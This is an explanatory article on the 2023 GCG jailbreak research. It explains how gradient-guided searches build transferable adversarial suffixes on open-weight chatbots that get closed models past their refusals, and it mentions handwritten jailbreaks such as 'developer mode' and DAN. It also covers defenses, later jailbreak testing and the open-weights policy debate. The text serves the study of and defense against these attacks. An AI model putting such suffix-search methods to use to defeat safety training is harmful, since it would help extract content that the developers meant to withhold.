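# Transferable adversarial suffixes (GCG) and the argument that open weights endanger closed models

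## The 2023 attack and its results

A transferable adversarial suffix is a string of text, usually close to gibberish, that an attacker adds to the end of a request to make a chatbot answer when it would otherwise refuse. It is adversarial because a computer search built it to defeat the model's training, and transferable because it also works on chatbots other than the one the search used. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, described an automated method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), for finding such strings. They ran the search on small chatbots that anyone can download, then pasted the resulting strings into ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, whose makers do not offer them for download. The strings worked on those chatbots a good part of the time.

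The finding soon became part of a debate about whether AI companies should publish their models. If people can use a public model to develop attacks that also work on private ones, publishing it puts other companies' products at risk. On the other hand, outside researchers could find the weakness only because public models existed. The strength of each argument depends on the experiment's results, which varied a great deal from one chatbot to the next.

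### Chatbots, refusals and jailbreaks

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that predicts how a text will continue. The model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers its developer adjusts during training.

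The developer first trains the model on an enormous quantity of internet text, including some that nobody would want a product to repeat. A second, smaller round of training, called fine-tuning, uses examples of how an assistant should behave, including refusals of harmful requests. In the talk *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Kolter (2023), one of the inventors of GCG, explained that a few such examples have a large effect because the model generalizes from them to harmful requests it has never seen. "Alignment training" here means only this fine-tuning to refuse, although the word "alignment" has broader uses.

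Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download, run and alter these open-weight models. Examples include Meta's Llama 2 and Vicuna, a chatbot that an academic team built on an earlier Meta model. The developer of a closed model, such as GPT-4 or Claude, keeps the weights private, and everyone else uses the model through a website or a programming interface. A white-box attack uses the model's weights, while a black-box attack works only by sending inputs and reading outputs.

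A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its alignment training taught it to refuse. Before GCG, jailbreaks relied on invented scenarios. Science News' *AI chatbots can be tricked into misbehaving. Can scientists stop it?* describes how users told ChatGPT that it was in "developer mode", or asked it to play a chatbot called DAN that could "do anything now". People had to come up with each trick themselves, and developers could train it away once it became known.

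GCG grew out of research on image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy and colleagues (2013) found that a barely visible change to a picture could make a neural network misclassify it. In a well-known case, a network labelled an altered photograph of a school bus as an ostrich. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues also found that the same change could fool a second network trained on different pictures, an effect known as transfer. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) called transfer the most intriguing fact about adversarial examples. The effect was familiar by 2023, but nobody had shown that attacks could reliably transfer to commercial chatbots and overcome their refusals.

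In June 2023, a month before GCG appeared, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues published *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023). They used two existing automated text attacks to try to make Vicuna produce chosen toxic words, and the better attack succeeded about 8% of the time at most. They also tested the attacks on cases where brute-force search had shown that a working input existed, and the attacks failed to find those inputs as well. The low success rate therefore reflected weak attacks and was little evidence that the model was robust. Doctored images easily defeated the alignment of chatbots that accept pictures, and Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack would do the same to text-only models.

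### How GCG finds a suffix

GCG searches for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin its reply with something like "Sure, here is", followed by a restatement of the request. The search needs a goal that a computer can measure, and "make the model misbehave" is too vague. A complete harmful answer would be too narrow a target, since many different answers would do. A language model generates each token based on the ones before it, so a reply that opens by agreeing tends to go on to comply with the request. Carlini and colleagues had relied on the same tendency.

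Write *x* for the request, *s* for the suffix and *y* for the affirmative opening. The search then tries to solve

$$\min_{s}\; -\log p(y \mid x, s)$$

Here *p(y | x, s)* is the probability that the model, given the request and the suffix, starts its reply with *y*. The program computes it by multiplying the probability of the first token of *y* by the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end of the phrase. The negative logarithm of this probability is the loss, which falls as the opening becomes more likely. A probability of one in a thousand gives a loss of about 6.9, and one half gives about 0.7. The request never changes. To find a universal suffix, one that works on many different requests, the search looks for a single string that lowers the total loss over several requests and models.

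Lowering the loss is much easier with a picture than with a sentence. A pixel is a number, so a program can change it very slightly. The program can also calculate the gradient, meaning the direction and steepness with which the loss changes as each pixel changes, and use it to lower the loss in many small steps. Text does not allow small steps, because a word can only be swapped for another whole word. There are also too many possible suffixes to try them all. *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a later web article by Zou, Wang and colleagues that shares its title with Kolter's talk, puts the vocabulary of models like Llama at about 32,000 tokens. With a vocabulary that size, there are about a billion possible suffixes of only two tokens.

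GCG gets around this by using the gradient to suggest token swaps. It calculates how the loss would change if a little of another token were blended into a given position. Tokens can't actually be blended, so the estimates are rough, but they are good enough to pick a shortlist of promising swaps. The program then tries swaps from the shortlist one at a time, running the model on each altered text to measure the true loss. It keeps the best swap and repeats the process.

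This harmless example uses invented numbers. Suppose a small model, asked to name a fruit, nearly always answers "apple", and we want a suffix that makes it answer "pear". The suffix starts as three filler words, and the probability of "pear" is 2%. The program uses the gradient to choose three swaps to try: "orchard" in the second position, "green" in the first and "violin" in the third. The gradient ranks "violin" highest, but when the program tries each swap, "violin" lowers the probability to 1%, while "green" raises it to 3% and "orchard" to 5%. The program keeps "orchard" and starts the next round from there. After many rounds, the suffix may produce "pear" nearly every time and still read like nonsense, because the procedure doesn't reward making sense.

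Most of these parts already existed. In *AutoPrompt* (2020), Shin and colleagues had used gradients to shortlist tokens for prompts that would get a language model to perform classification tasks. AutoPrompt picks one position in the string and considers replacements only there, while GCG considers replacements at every position before choosing one. Zou and colleagues call this a "seemingly minor change", and credit their success to the combination of the search, the affirmative opening and the use of several requests and models at once.

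Both steps in each round require the model's weights. The exact check uses the precise probability of a reply that the model is at first very unlikely to give, and the gradient is calculated backwards through the whole network. A person typing into ChatGPT sees a refusal but gets neither the probability nor the gradient. The attack therefore has to begin on an open-weight model, which researchers call the source model.

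### Results with access to the weights

Zou and colleagues wrote a benchmark, AdvBench, with 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful requests. In the string test, the model had to output a given text word for word. In the request test, it had to make a reasonable attempt at complying, which a person sometimes judged. The attack success rate is the share of test items on which the attack worked. For requests, a compliant answer counts as a success even if it is inaccurate or useless.

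The white-box experiments used the smallest Vicuna, with 7 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| Model and test | AutoPrompt | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, exact strings | 25% | 88% |
| Vicuna-7B, a separate suffix for each request | 95% | 99% |
| Vicuna-7B, one suffix on 100 new requests | 98% | 98% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, exact strings | 3% | 57% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, a separate suffix for each request | 45% | 56% |
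| Llama-2-7B-Chat, one suffix on 100 new requests | 35% | 84% |

The older search, AutoPrompt, overcame Vicuna's refusals about as often as GCG did. Both searches used the new objective, which suggests that aiming for an affirmative opening accounted for much of their success. Vicuna was also easy to attack. Its makers warned in LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) that they had not optimized it enough to guarantee safety. Llama 2 was harder to attack, and on requests that the search had not used, GCG succeeded 84% of the time, against 35% for AutoPrompt. Two other methods, PEZ and GBDA, almost always failed on Llama 2. Anyone with the weights could therefore use a single string to overcome most of the refusals of a model that Meta had trained to refuse.

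### Results on closed models

According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, the team had been attacking Meta's open chatbot when Zifan Wang, one of the four authors, decided to try the attack on ChatGPT, a closed model, and the team was surprised to find that it worked.

The team used two open-weight chatbots, Vicuna and Guanaco, to find the suffixes that fooled GPT-4. It found two of them on Vicuna alone, using two sizes of the model, and a third on Vicuna and Guanaco together. Llama-2-Chat was only a target in the transfer experiment.

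The paper tested these suffixes on 388 requests that were not used in the search. The table shows the share of these requests that each closed model complied with. "One suffix" is the string found using Vicuna and Guanaco together.

| Closed model | No attack | One suffix | Any of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
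| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM-2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The attack's 46.9% success rate on GPT-4 comes to about 182 of the 388 requests. GPT-4 complied with about 31 when asked directly, so the attack added roughly 150. Asking it in plain words to start with "Sure, here's" raised the rate to 13.1%, so anyone could get a little of the effect without searching for a suffix. For Claude 2, 2.1% comes to about 8 requests. Saying that the attack "worked on ChatGPT and Claude" leaves out this large gap between GPT-4 and Claude 2, and the slightly larger one between Claude 1 and Claude 2, both from the same company.

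The right-hand column counts a request as a success if any of up to four strings worked (the three suffixes and a longer string made by joining them), so extra attempts can only raise the score. If each string had worked on GPT-4 29% of the time, independently of the others, four attempts would have succeeded on about 75% of requests. The real figure was 46.9%, so the strings must have tended to succeed and fail on the same requests. The right-hand column fairly describes a determined attacker, who can try four strings with almost no effort. The middle column is a better guide to what happens when someone copies a single string from the internet, but even that result depends on the string. The better of the two suffixes found on Vicuna alone reached 34.5% on GPT-4 but only 2.6% on Claude 1.

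The attack had more chances to succeed against PaLM-2, Google's model. The GPT and Claude models gave one repeatable answer to each input, but PaLM-2's answers varied from run to run, so the authors checked eight of them and counted a success if any one complied. With four strings, that allows up to 32 answers per request. PaLM-2's 66.0% is therefore not comparable with the figures above it, and the table does not show that PaLM-2 was easier to break than GPT-4.

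The paper also reports its main results inconsistently. The running text gives success rates of 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, the table gives 86.6% and 46.9%, and the introduction gives up to 84% for the two models. The difference between the text and the table hardly matters for GPT-3.5, but for GPT-4 it amounts to about 26 requests, and only the text's figure would mean the attack worked more than half the time. The table is the safer source because it lists each figure with the scoring method that produced it.

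The paper shows a harmful answer from Claude 2, but the suffix produced it only after a person had primed the model with a handwritten exchange. The authors also suspected that a filter on Claude's chat website was screening requests before they reached the model, which would make the model look more resistant to the attack than it was. They add that the API had no such filter.

### Why the suffixes might have carried over

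LMSYS made Vicuna by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that users had had with ChatGPT and then shared. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation, and it makes the two behave alike. A string that exploits a quirk of Vicuna may therefore exploit a quirk that Vicuna picked up from ChatGPT. Zou and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why the attack succeeded more often on the GPT models than on Claude.

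How much open weights endanger closed models depends on why the suffixes transfer. If distillation explains it, the danger to a closed model comes mainly from open models trained to imitate it, and other open models might be of little use to an attacker. If suffixes transfer between models in general, an attacker could use any capable open model.

The 2023 figures only partly fit the distillation account. GPT-3.5 had by far the highest attack success rate, as expected. But GPT-4 was no more vulnerable than Claude 1 when success meant that any of several suffixes worked, and Vicuna's makers had not trained it on Claude's conversations. Kolter accepted that distillation could play a part but thought it could not explain the success on other companies' models, and he rejected similar architecture as the cause. He thought the most likely explanation was that all these models learn from much the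 same internet text. They may pick up the same statistical patterns, which help with prediction but mean nothing to a human reader. Nicholas Carlini offered a similar guess in a talk that Science News reported. Kolter said all of this was hypothesis, and later attempts to repeat the transfer from other source models provide more direct evidence than the original experiment.

### Disclosure and publication

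The researchers told OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about their preliminary results before publishing. On July 27, the day the paper came out, Metz (2023) reported in the New York Times article *Researchers Poke Holes in Safety Controls of ChatGPT and Other Chatbots* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had heard earlier that week. All three replied that they were working on their defenses. The researchers released their code and some of the suffixes and, according to Metz, held others back to limit misuse.

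Zou and colleagues defend publication by arguing that secrecy would have achieved very little. The technique was simple, similar ones had already been published, and any dedicated team would have found it. Handwritten jailbreaks were circulating widely, so one more way of getting a chatbot to misbehave added little harm "for the time being". The researchers expected the harm to grow as companies gave language models the power to act on their own, and wanted the weakness known before that happened. The argument is reasonable for the chatbots of 2023, but it also implies that the harm could later outweigh the benefit, when the method would still be public.

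They also expected the published strings to stop working soon, and developers did take steps against them. Kolter said in December 2023 that the companies had probably done little more than block the exact string that appeared in the press.

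## What the result says about alignment training

Blocking a published string doesn't change the model, so the next string a search finds may work just as well. The result therefore raised the broader question of whether developers can make refusals robust with more and better fine-tuning, or whether fine-tuning a finished model always leaves the cause of the problem in place.

### The case against alignment training

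A suffix contains no chemistry or computer code, so any such knowledge in the model's answer was already in the model when it refused. Fine-tuning had trained the model to withhold the answer without removing its ability to give it. Zou and colleagues consider their results consistent with a conjecture by Yotam Wolf and others that adversarial prompts can always elicit a behavior that training makes rarer but does not remove. Their scores don't measure how much dangerous ability was left, though, because a compliant answer counted as a success even when it was wrong.

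In alignment training, developers had mostly prepared models for tricks that people write by hand, which made sense while people were the attackers. But a model trained to refuse harmful requests disguised as role play or invented scenarios won't necessarily resist strings that no person would write. An automated search also works faster than a person and can keep generating new attempts.

The history of computer vision gave further grounds for pessimism. Researchers had spent about ten years trying to protect image classifiers from doctored pictures. The most effective method was adversarial training, in which developers attack a model while training it and teach it the right response to each attack. Yet Zou and colleagues wrote in 2023 that hardly anyone used the leading defenses in practice. The defenses needed too much computing power, made the classifier worse at ordinary pictures, and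 usually protected it against only a narrowly defined type of attack. Detectors meant to screen out doctored pictures had "universally failed", because an attacker could search for a picture that fooled both the detector and the classifier.

"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" concludes from this record that the field should consider "rigorous wholesale alternatives" to the after-the-fact "repair" of models that can already produce harmful content. It doesn't propose one, but it asks whether developers could change pretraining so that the problem never arises.

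The comparison with vision is suggestive but weaker than it looks. A doctored picture can look normal to a person, while a GCG suffix is conspicuous, and Zou and colleagues point out that text has no equivalent of an invisible change. An image classifier also has to label every picture it receives, whereas a chatbot can decline to answer, which lets its developer treat strange input with suspicion.

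### The evidence from newer models

The best evidence on the other side comes from the same paper. The attacks succeeded less often on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5, and far less often on Claude 2 than on Claude 1. Zou and colleagues call this trend "very notable" and admit that it counts somewhat against the prediction that attacks will always succeed. If one company could improve that much between two versions of its model, the problem may be with early alignment training rather than alignment training in general.

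"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" gives two reasons for caution. First, GPT-4 may have resisted the suffixes better than GPT-3.5 only because it was less like Vicuna, which was trained on GPT-3.5's outputs. The paper suggests testing this by distilling open models from GPT-4 and Claude and checking whether suffixes found on those models succeed more often. Second, a filter seemed to screen messages on Claude's website, so Claude's results may not reflect the model alone. The paper expects attackers to get around such filters, as they did with similar detectors in computer vision, and a handwritten exchange used on Claude 2 appeared to do so.

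Neither reason explains the difference between Claude 1 and Claude 2 very well, since Vicuna imitated neither model and the filter covered only the website. A more serious problem is that the suffixes were never designed for Claude 2. Someone with its weights could have run the search on it directly, as the team did with Llama 2. Carlini and colleagues had already shown that a weak attack can easily make a fragile model look robust. Claude 2's low score shows that this attack failed, but it is little evidence that a better one would fail too.

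Even so, Anthropic's customers and the people trying to misuse its product did not have Claude 2's weights either. The attack that mattered to them was the one that could be run without the weights, and Claude 2 was a large improvement against it.

### What a suffix does inside a model

Two years later, *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) examined how the suffixes work. The researchers, at Tel Aviv University, used GCG to make 1,200 suffixes on Gemma2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google. They made each suffix for a single request, then tried them all on 741 harmful requests, nearly 900,000 prompts in total. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the best worked on between 20% and 60%.

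To find out why some suffixes were so much stronger, the researchers examined attention, the part of a language model that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Chat software places a few fixed markers after the user's message to signal that the reply starts there. When the researchers cut the attention from the suffix to these markers in 1,000 successful jailbreaks, nearly all of them failed. Cutting other routes out of the suffix had much less effect. When they instead copied the attention output at the markers from a successful attack into a failed attack on the same request, most of the failed attacks succeeded.

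In some layers of the network, almost everything that attention brought to the last marker came from the suffix, and almost none of it from the harmful request. The more universal the suffix, the more it dominated. One plausible reading is that the start of the reply is determined at a point where the suffix far outweighs the request the model was trained to refuse. The request still affects the rest of the reply, since the model goes on to answer it.

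The suffix also does more than get the model to say "Sure". When the researchers forced the reply to open with an agreement, blocking the same route still stopped most of the attacks for most suffixes. GCG rewards only the affirmative opening, so the suffixes it found have a stronger effect than the one it optimizes for.

These results fit the critics' view that refusal is a thin layer over intact abilities. Ben-Tov and colleagues connect them with other research suggesting that alignment training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply. Knowing where the weakness lies also makes it easier to treat. By damping the suffix's influence, the team at least halved the attack success rate with little effect on the model's usefulness, though this did not eliminate the problem. Their models were also small, with the main checks repeated on Qwen and Llama models of up to 8 billion parameters,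 so a large closed model may not fail in the same way.

### SmoothLLM

Another defense exploits the fragility of the suffixes. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, found that randomly changing about 10% of a suffix's characters could push its success rate below 1%. A few changed characters usually disable a string that a search has tuned token by token, but leave an ordinary question understandable.

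SmoothLLM makes several copies of each incoming message and randomly alters some characters in every copy. It doesn't need to detect or locate a suffix first. The model answers all the copies, and a separate program, the judge, labels each answer as harmful or harmless. SmoothLLM then returns one of the answers with the majority label.

Suppose each altered copy has a probability α of getting a harmless answer. With *N* copies, and ties counting as harmless, the probability that the defense works is

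$$\sum_{N/2\,\le\,k\,\le\,N}\frac{N!}{k!\,(N-k)!}\,(1-\alpha)^{N-k}\,\alpha^{k}$$

Here *k* is the number of copies that get harmless answers, so the sum gives the chance that at least half of them do. If α is 0.8, ten copies raise the probability of a safe result from 80% to about 99%. But voting helps only when the alterations usually break the attack. If α is 0.4, ten copies lower the probability to about 37%. To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assume that a suffix always fails once a certain number of its characters have changed. The guarantee depends on that assumption and on the judge being right.

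In their experiments, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to an unprotected Vicuna and about half of those to Llama 2. Using two altered copies of each message reduced these rates to 14% and 3%, and using more than six reduced both below 1%. The researchers also designed a version of GCG to beat the defense, but it did no better than the original.

SmoothLLM gives much less protection against jailbreaks that work through their meaning, because a persuasive paragraph with a few typos is still persuasive. Robey and colleagues tested it on PAIR, an automated method that writes jailbreaks in ordinary language. PAIR's success rate fell by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5, but only by half on Vicuna and GPT-4. A simpler defense, the perplexity filter, rejects text to which a language model assigns very low probability. It stopped GCG almost completely, but according to *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language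 Models* (2025), such filters do less against attacks that read more naturally.

SmoothLLM can also make a model perform worse for ordinary users. In one setting, Llama 2's score on a test of everyday physical reasoning dropped from 76.7% to 70.3%. A modified version, which answers the original message unless the vote indicates an attack, avoided the drop in performance on a test of following instructions.

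Robey and colleagues argue that the attacker does most of the computing, since GCG needs about 256,000 queries to produce one suffix and SmoothLLM typically needs at most 20 to resist it. This comparison makes the defense look more efficient than it is, because an attacker can reuse a universal suffix without generating it again, while the company has to run extra copies of every message from every user. At 20 copies per message, the company's extra queries would exceed the attacker's total after roughly 13,500 messages.

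### Robustness in 2026

SmoothLLM protects a model without making the model itself more robust, so the suffix works again if the wrapper is removed. By 2026 this difference between a model and the system around it had become central, because companies were putting many layers of protection around their most capable models.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a family of models released in July, describes several layers of protection. Besides training the models to refuse, OpenAI uses classifiers that analyze the internal activity of the two larger models, a monitor that can block a harmful answer, and checks for suspicious patterns across a user's account. The company also used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, so developers now prepare for automated attacks as well as human trickery.

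OpenAI measured the best jailbreak from that search on a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of them, compared with 83.6% for the model without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0%, and after further fixes it solved none. The 83.0% result is better evidence for the "hidden abilities" argument than anything in the 2023 paper because it measures completed tasks, not just attempts to comply. The drop to zero shows how much protection the surrounding system can add to a model, at least against an attack its developer already knows.

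Outside experts have kept finding attacks that the developer did not know about. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined the safeguards for GPT-5.5. OpenAI reported that after six hours of expert work, the institute found a universal jailbreak that drew prohibited answers to every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acts as an agent. Both the model and the deployed safeguards failed. OpenAI then made several changes, but a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

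UK AISI later found universal jailbreaks in every round of its GPT-5.6 tests, often within hours. An outside attacker would probably need longer, because the testers could see the monitor's reasoning and get instant feedback from the classifiers, which a real attacker could not. OpenAI worked on fixes for the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expected more testing to reveal similar ones.

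A jailbreak that takes hours can still be a large improvement for defenders. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), UK AISI researcher Xander Davies reported that every leading model the institute had tested could be jailbroken, but that the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models released six months apart. He found only a weak correlation between a model's capability and its resistance to jailbreaks, and credited the gains to companies' work on safeguards. Newer models are therefore not automatically safer. The best result for defenders came in January 2026, when Anthropic reported no universal jailbreaks after more than 1,700 hours of testing on one set of defenses. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, discusses this result alongside UK AISI's later jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which also took only hours.

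Training the model itself has improved too. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and attributes the gain to new training techniques. This is evidence against the idea that alignment training can't be made more robust. But Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, and an attacker needs only some requests to get through.

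The old complaints about vision defenses still partly apply, although companies now use their defenses in real products. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says Astra became safer on harmful requests while refusing fewer harmless ones, a combination vision researchers struggled to achieve. But OpenAI also warned that Astra's extra checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, and CNAS notes that Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5's safeguards cautious enough to catch some innocent requests. Companies have accepted these drawbacks and kept repairing finished models. The repairs work much better than they did in 2023, but they still don't keep out expert attackers.

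## The two uses of the result in the open-weight debate

Expert attackers can still jailbreak well-protected closed models, so it matters how much help they get from models that anyone can download. Both sides of the open-weight debate cite the 2023 result, critics as evidence that open release is dangerous and supporters as evidence that it is beneficial. They agree about what happened in the experiment but not about what would have happened without the open models.

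### How open weights could endanger closed models

The argument against open release has four steps:

1. The search for a suffix needs a model's weights.
2. Suffixes found on an open model also work on closed ones.
3. This adds harm beyond what attackers could do with other jailbreaks, or by misusing the open model itself.
4. Withholding the weights of future models would reduce that harm.

The GCG experiments support the first two steps, at least for the models of 2023. The other two concern what attackers would do if there were fewer open models, which attack success rates can't show. Someone could accept that suffixes transfer and still favor open release because they think attackers already had easier ways to do the same damage.

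Metz's New York Times article connected the finding with the dispute over open release on the day the paper came out. That autumn, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, by Elizabeth Seger of the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), gave a fuller version of the argument. The report describes three ways in which published weights help people misuse AI: users can run the model without its safety filters, fine-tune it for harmful purposes, or use the weights to find jailbreaks, including ones that work on unaltered copies. Seger and colleagues give GCG as the example of a jailbreak found this way and conclude from it that "open-sourcing one model can expose the vulnerabilities of others".

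The usual worry about open models is that people will strip a model's filters or retrain it, making the model itself dangerous. Its developer can try to estimate that danger before release. But a suffix found using an open model can also work on closed models, harming companies that kept their weights private. A developer could therefore be right that its own model is too weak to be dangerous and still misjudge the effect of releasing it.

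Seger and colleagues slightly overstate the evidence. They write that the suffixes "reliably" make a model obey, and list Claude among the models affected, although the attack worked on only about 2% of requests to Claude 2. Their recommendation also fits the example poorly. They accept that open release has so far brought substantial net benefits, and want developers to withhold only some highly capable future models, at least at first. But the suffixes that worked on GPT-4 came from Vicuna and Guanaco, two small chatbots that nobody would have withheld on those grounds. Withholding the most capable models would protect closed ones from this attack only if attacking future closed models required suffixes from similarly advanced open ones.

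In the report, Seger and colleagues also consider whether publication helps attackers or defenders more, using factors from Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe. These include whether attackers would have learned the same thing anyway, how many people will work on a fix, whether a good fix exists and how easily it spreads. For ordinary software, the factors usually favor defenders, because a patch tends to solve the problem completely and automatic updates deliver it. For AI, Seger and colleagues tentatively expect publication to help attackers more, because nobody fully understands how the models work and fixes are rarely complete.

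Transferred suffixes have no complete fix, which helps attackers. But a company that runs a closed model controls every copy, so it can add a new defense for all its users at once. The developer of an open model with the same weakness can publish a safer version but can't make anyone switch to it.

### How open weights exposed the flaw

Supporters of open release can present the same result as a success. University researchers found a weakness in chatbots they had downloaded, discovered that it also affected the leading commercial products, and warned the companies before telling the public. Other researchers then used open models to develop defenses. Robey and colleagues tested SmoothLLM on Vicuna and Llama 2, and Ben-Tov and colleagues could trace a suffix's effect through Gemma only because they could read and alter its internal activity.

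On this view, the closed models were vulnerable whether or not anyone published weights. Without open models, the public would have known less about the weakness, but anyone who found another way to exploit it could still have done so.

Seger and colleagues reply that much of this research doesn't require public weights. A developer could let vetted teams download a model, or give them a research interface with deeper access than customers get. It could also pay members of the public to report new flaws. They acknowledge that these alternatives have drawbacks. Developers might choose auditors who are unlikely to embarrass them, and some experts complain that existing interfaces reveal too little for serious research. An OpenAI bounty trial for ChatGPT drew more than 1,500 submissions, but seemed to turn up little that the company's own testers had missed.

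The GCG team would have struggled if it had needed to apply to developers for access. It needed gradients from several models, so it might have needed permission from more than one developer. The most important step, trying the strings on ChatGPT, was also unplanned, and an application process suits research that a team can describe in advance.

Defenses did follow the 2023 paper, but its effect on them is easy to exaggerate. Kolter doubted that the companies' first response went much beyond blocking the published string. Their protections have improved a great deal since then, but companies have also learned from years of handwritten jailbreaks and can attack their own models with full access to the weights. The paper probably deserves some credit for the improvement, though nobody has measured how much.

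### The marginal-risk reply

Much of the disagreement is about what to compare open models with. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that the relevant quantity is marginal risk, the risk that open models add beyond closed models and existing technology such as web search. An open model that gives someone dangerous information already on Wikipedia adds little risk, even if its answer looks alarming.

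Their framework has six steps. The table applies each of them to transferred suffixes.

| Step | What one would need to know about transferred suffixes |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Who would use a suffix on a closed model, and for what? |
| Existing risk | How easily could they jailbreak the closed model without any open model? |
| Existing defenses | Would the company's filters and account checks stop them? |
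| Evidence of marginal risk | How much more harm could they do with the suffix than without it? |
| Ease of defense | How quickly and cheaply could the company respond? |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | Which answers might change as models and defenses improve? |

The GCG experiments leave most of these questions open because they counted attempts to comply, whether or not the answers were useful. But Zou and colleagues defended publication by saying that the attack added little harm for the time being. This judgment about marginal risk counts against the third step of the argument for withholding weights.

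Kapoor and colleagues reviewed one study for each of seven kinds of misuse and found the risk analysis incomplete in all but the one on child sexual abuse material. For cybersecurity they chose the report by Seger and colleagues, and they faulted its discussion of malware for not comparing open models with other options, such as jailbreaking a closed model. They also listed the GCG paper among examples of research that open models made possible. Jailbreaks therefore support the case for open release in two ways. They are a weakness that researchers found using open weights, and they give reason to doubt that closed models are much safer.

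The GCG result complicates the second point. If attackers develop some of their jailbreaks on open models, then open weights are partly responsible for how easy closed models are to jailbreak. Comparing a new open model with today's closed models would then understate the risk. The fairer comparison is with how secure closed models would be if nobody could download similar models. Kapoor and colleagues allow for this, since their framework includes a baseline of risk without open models and permits hypothetical comparisons. But nobody can observe that baseline, so it has to be estimated from indirect evidence, such as how well suffixes transfer and how attackers manage without them.

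### The US government's report

In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required the Commerce Department to consult the public about models with widely available weights and report on their risks and benefits. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) handled the task.

NTIA opened the consultation in February 2024 with a request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, which already included the GCG result as a risk. NTIA wrote that some people believe open models help attackers develop attacks on proprietary ones, because developers train both on similar data, and cited Zou and colleagues in a footnote. The idea that similar training data explains transfer was still a hypothesis.

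Stanford HAI (2024), a university institute for AI research and policy, published one of the 332 comments NTIA received. Its 21 signatories wrote in a personal capacity, and several had worked on the marginal-risk framework. They don't cite the GCG paper. They ask the government to compare open models directly with closed ones and with existing technology, and argue that there was too little evidence for decisive recommendations about most risks. They also make a general case for research access, suggesting that open models "might allow us to mitigate the very same risks that their skeptics decry". The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024), a civil liberties group, also judges open models by their marginal risk and asks for more rigorous research.

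NTIA delivered its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in July 2024. The GCG finding appears under both risks and benefits in the chapter on public safety, which is also online as NTIA's *Public Safety*. In the discussion of risks, the agency writes that experiments on open weights often help researchers prepare for unknown attacks, but can also show malicious actors new ways to exploit closed models, because open models are easier to manipulate and can share properties with closed ones. Endnote 41 gives the example of a method for jailbreaking Llama 2 that also works on GPT-4 and Claude, citing the report by Seger and colleagues.

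The example is misleading because the suffixes that Zou and colleagues used on GPT-4 and Claude were optimized on Vicuna and Guanaco, not on Llama 2, which the team attacked separately. NTIA, which named Llama 2 but not Vicuna, probably took the mistake from Seger and colleagues, who wrote that the researchers had developed the method on "Vicuna-7B and Meta's LLaMA-2".

The choice of open model affects what the result shows. Llama 2 was Meta's flagship release, and its license forbade people to train other language models on its outputs. If a string found on Llama 2 had broken GPT-4, it would have been evidence that an independently developed open model can endanger a closed one. A string found on Vicuna is weaker evidence because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT conversations.

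NTIA writes that one benefit of open weights is that they let universities, nonprofits and individuals take part in safety research, such as finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Endnote 73 cites six papers in support, including the GCG paper by Zou and colleagues. Endnote 72 cites the same six papers for a different claim, that AI models with advanced hacking abilities could also strengthen cyber defense. The GCG paper is a reasonable example of safety research, but it has little to do with defending computer networks, and the repeated list looks like a copying error.

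In its February request for comment, the agency cited the paper directly as evidence of a risk. By July, in its chapter on public safety, it cited the paper directly only for benefits and relied on Seger and colleagues for the risk.

The agency also adopted marginal risk as its standard and set three conditions for counting a risk as marginal. It must be greater for open models than for closed ones. It must be greater for the large, capable models the report covers than for other technology, including smaller AI models. And it must come from future releases, beyond the risk from models whose weights are already public.

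Transferred suffixes do not easily meet the last two conditions. NTIA's report excludes models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the smaller Vicuna has 7 billion. Attackers can also keep using Vicuna and Guanaco whatever the government decides about later models. A future release would add to the danger only if it were a better source of suffixes than the models attackers already have.

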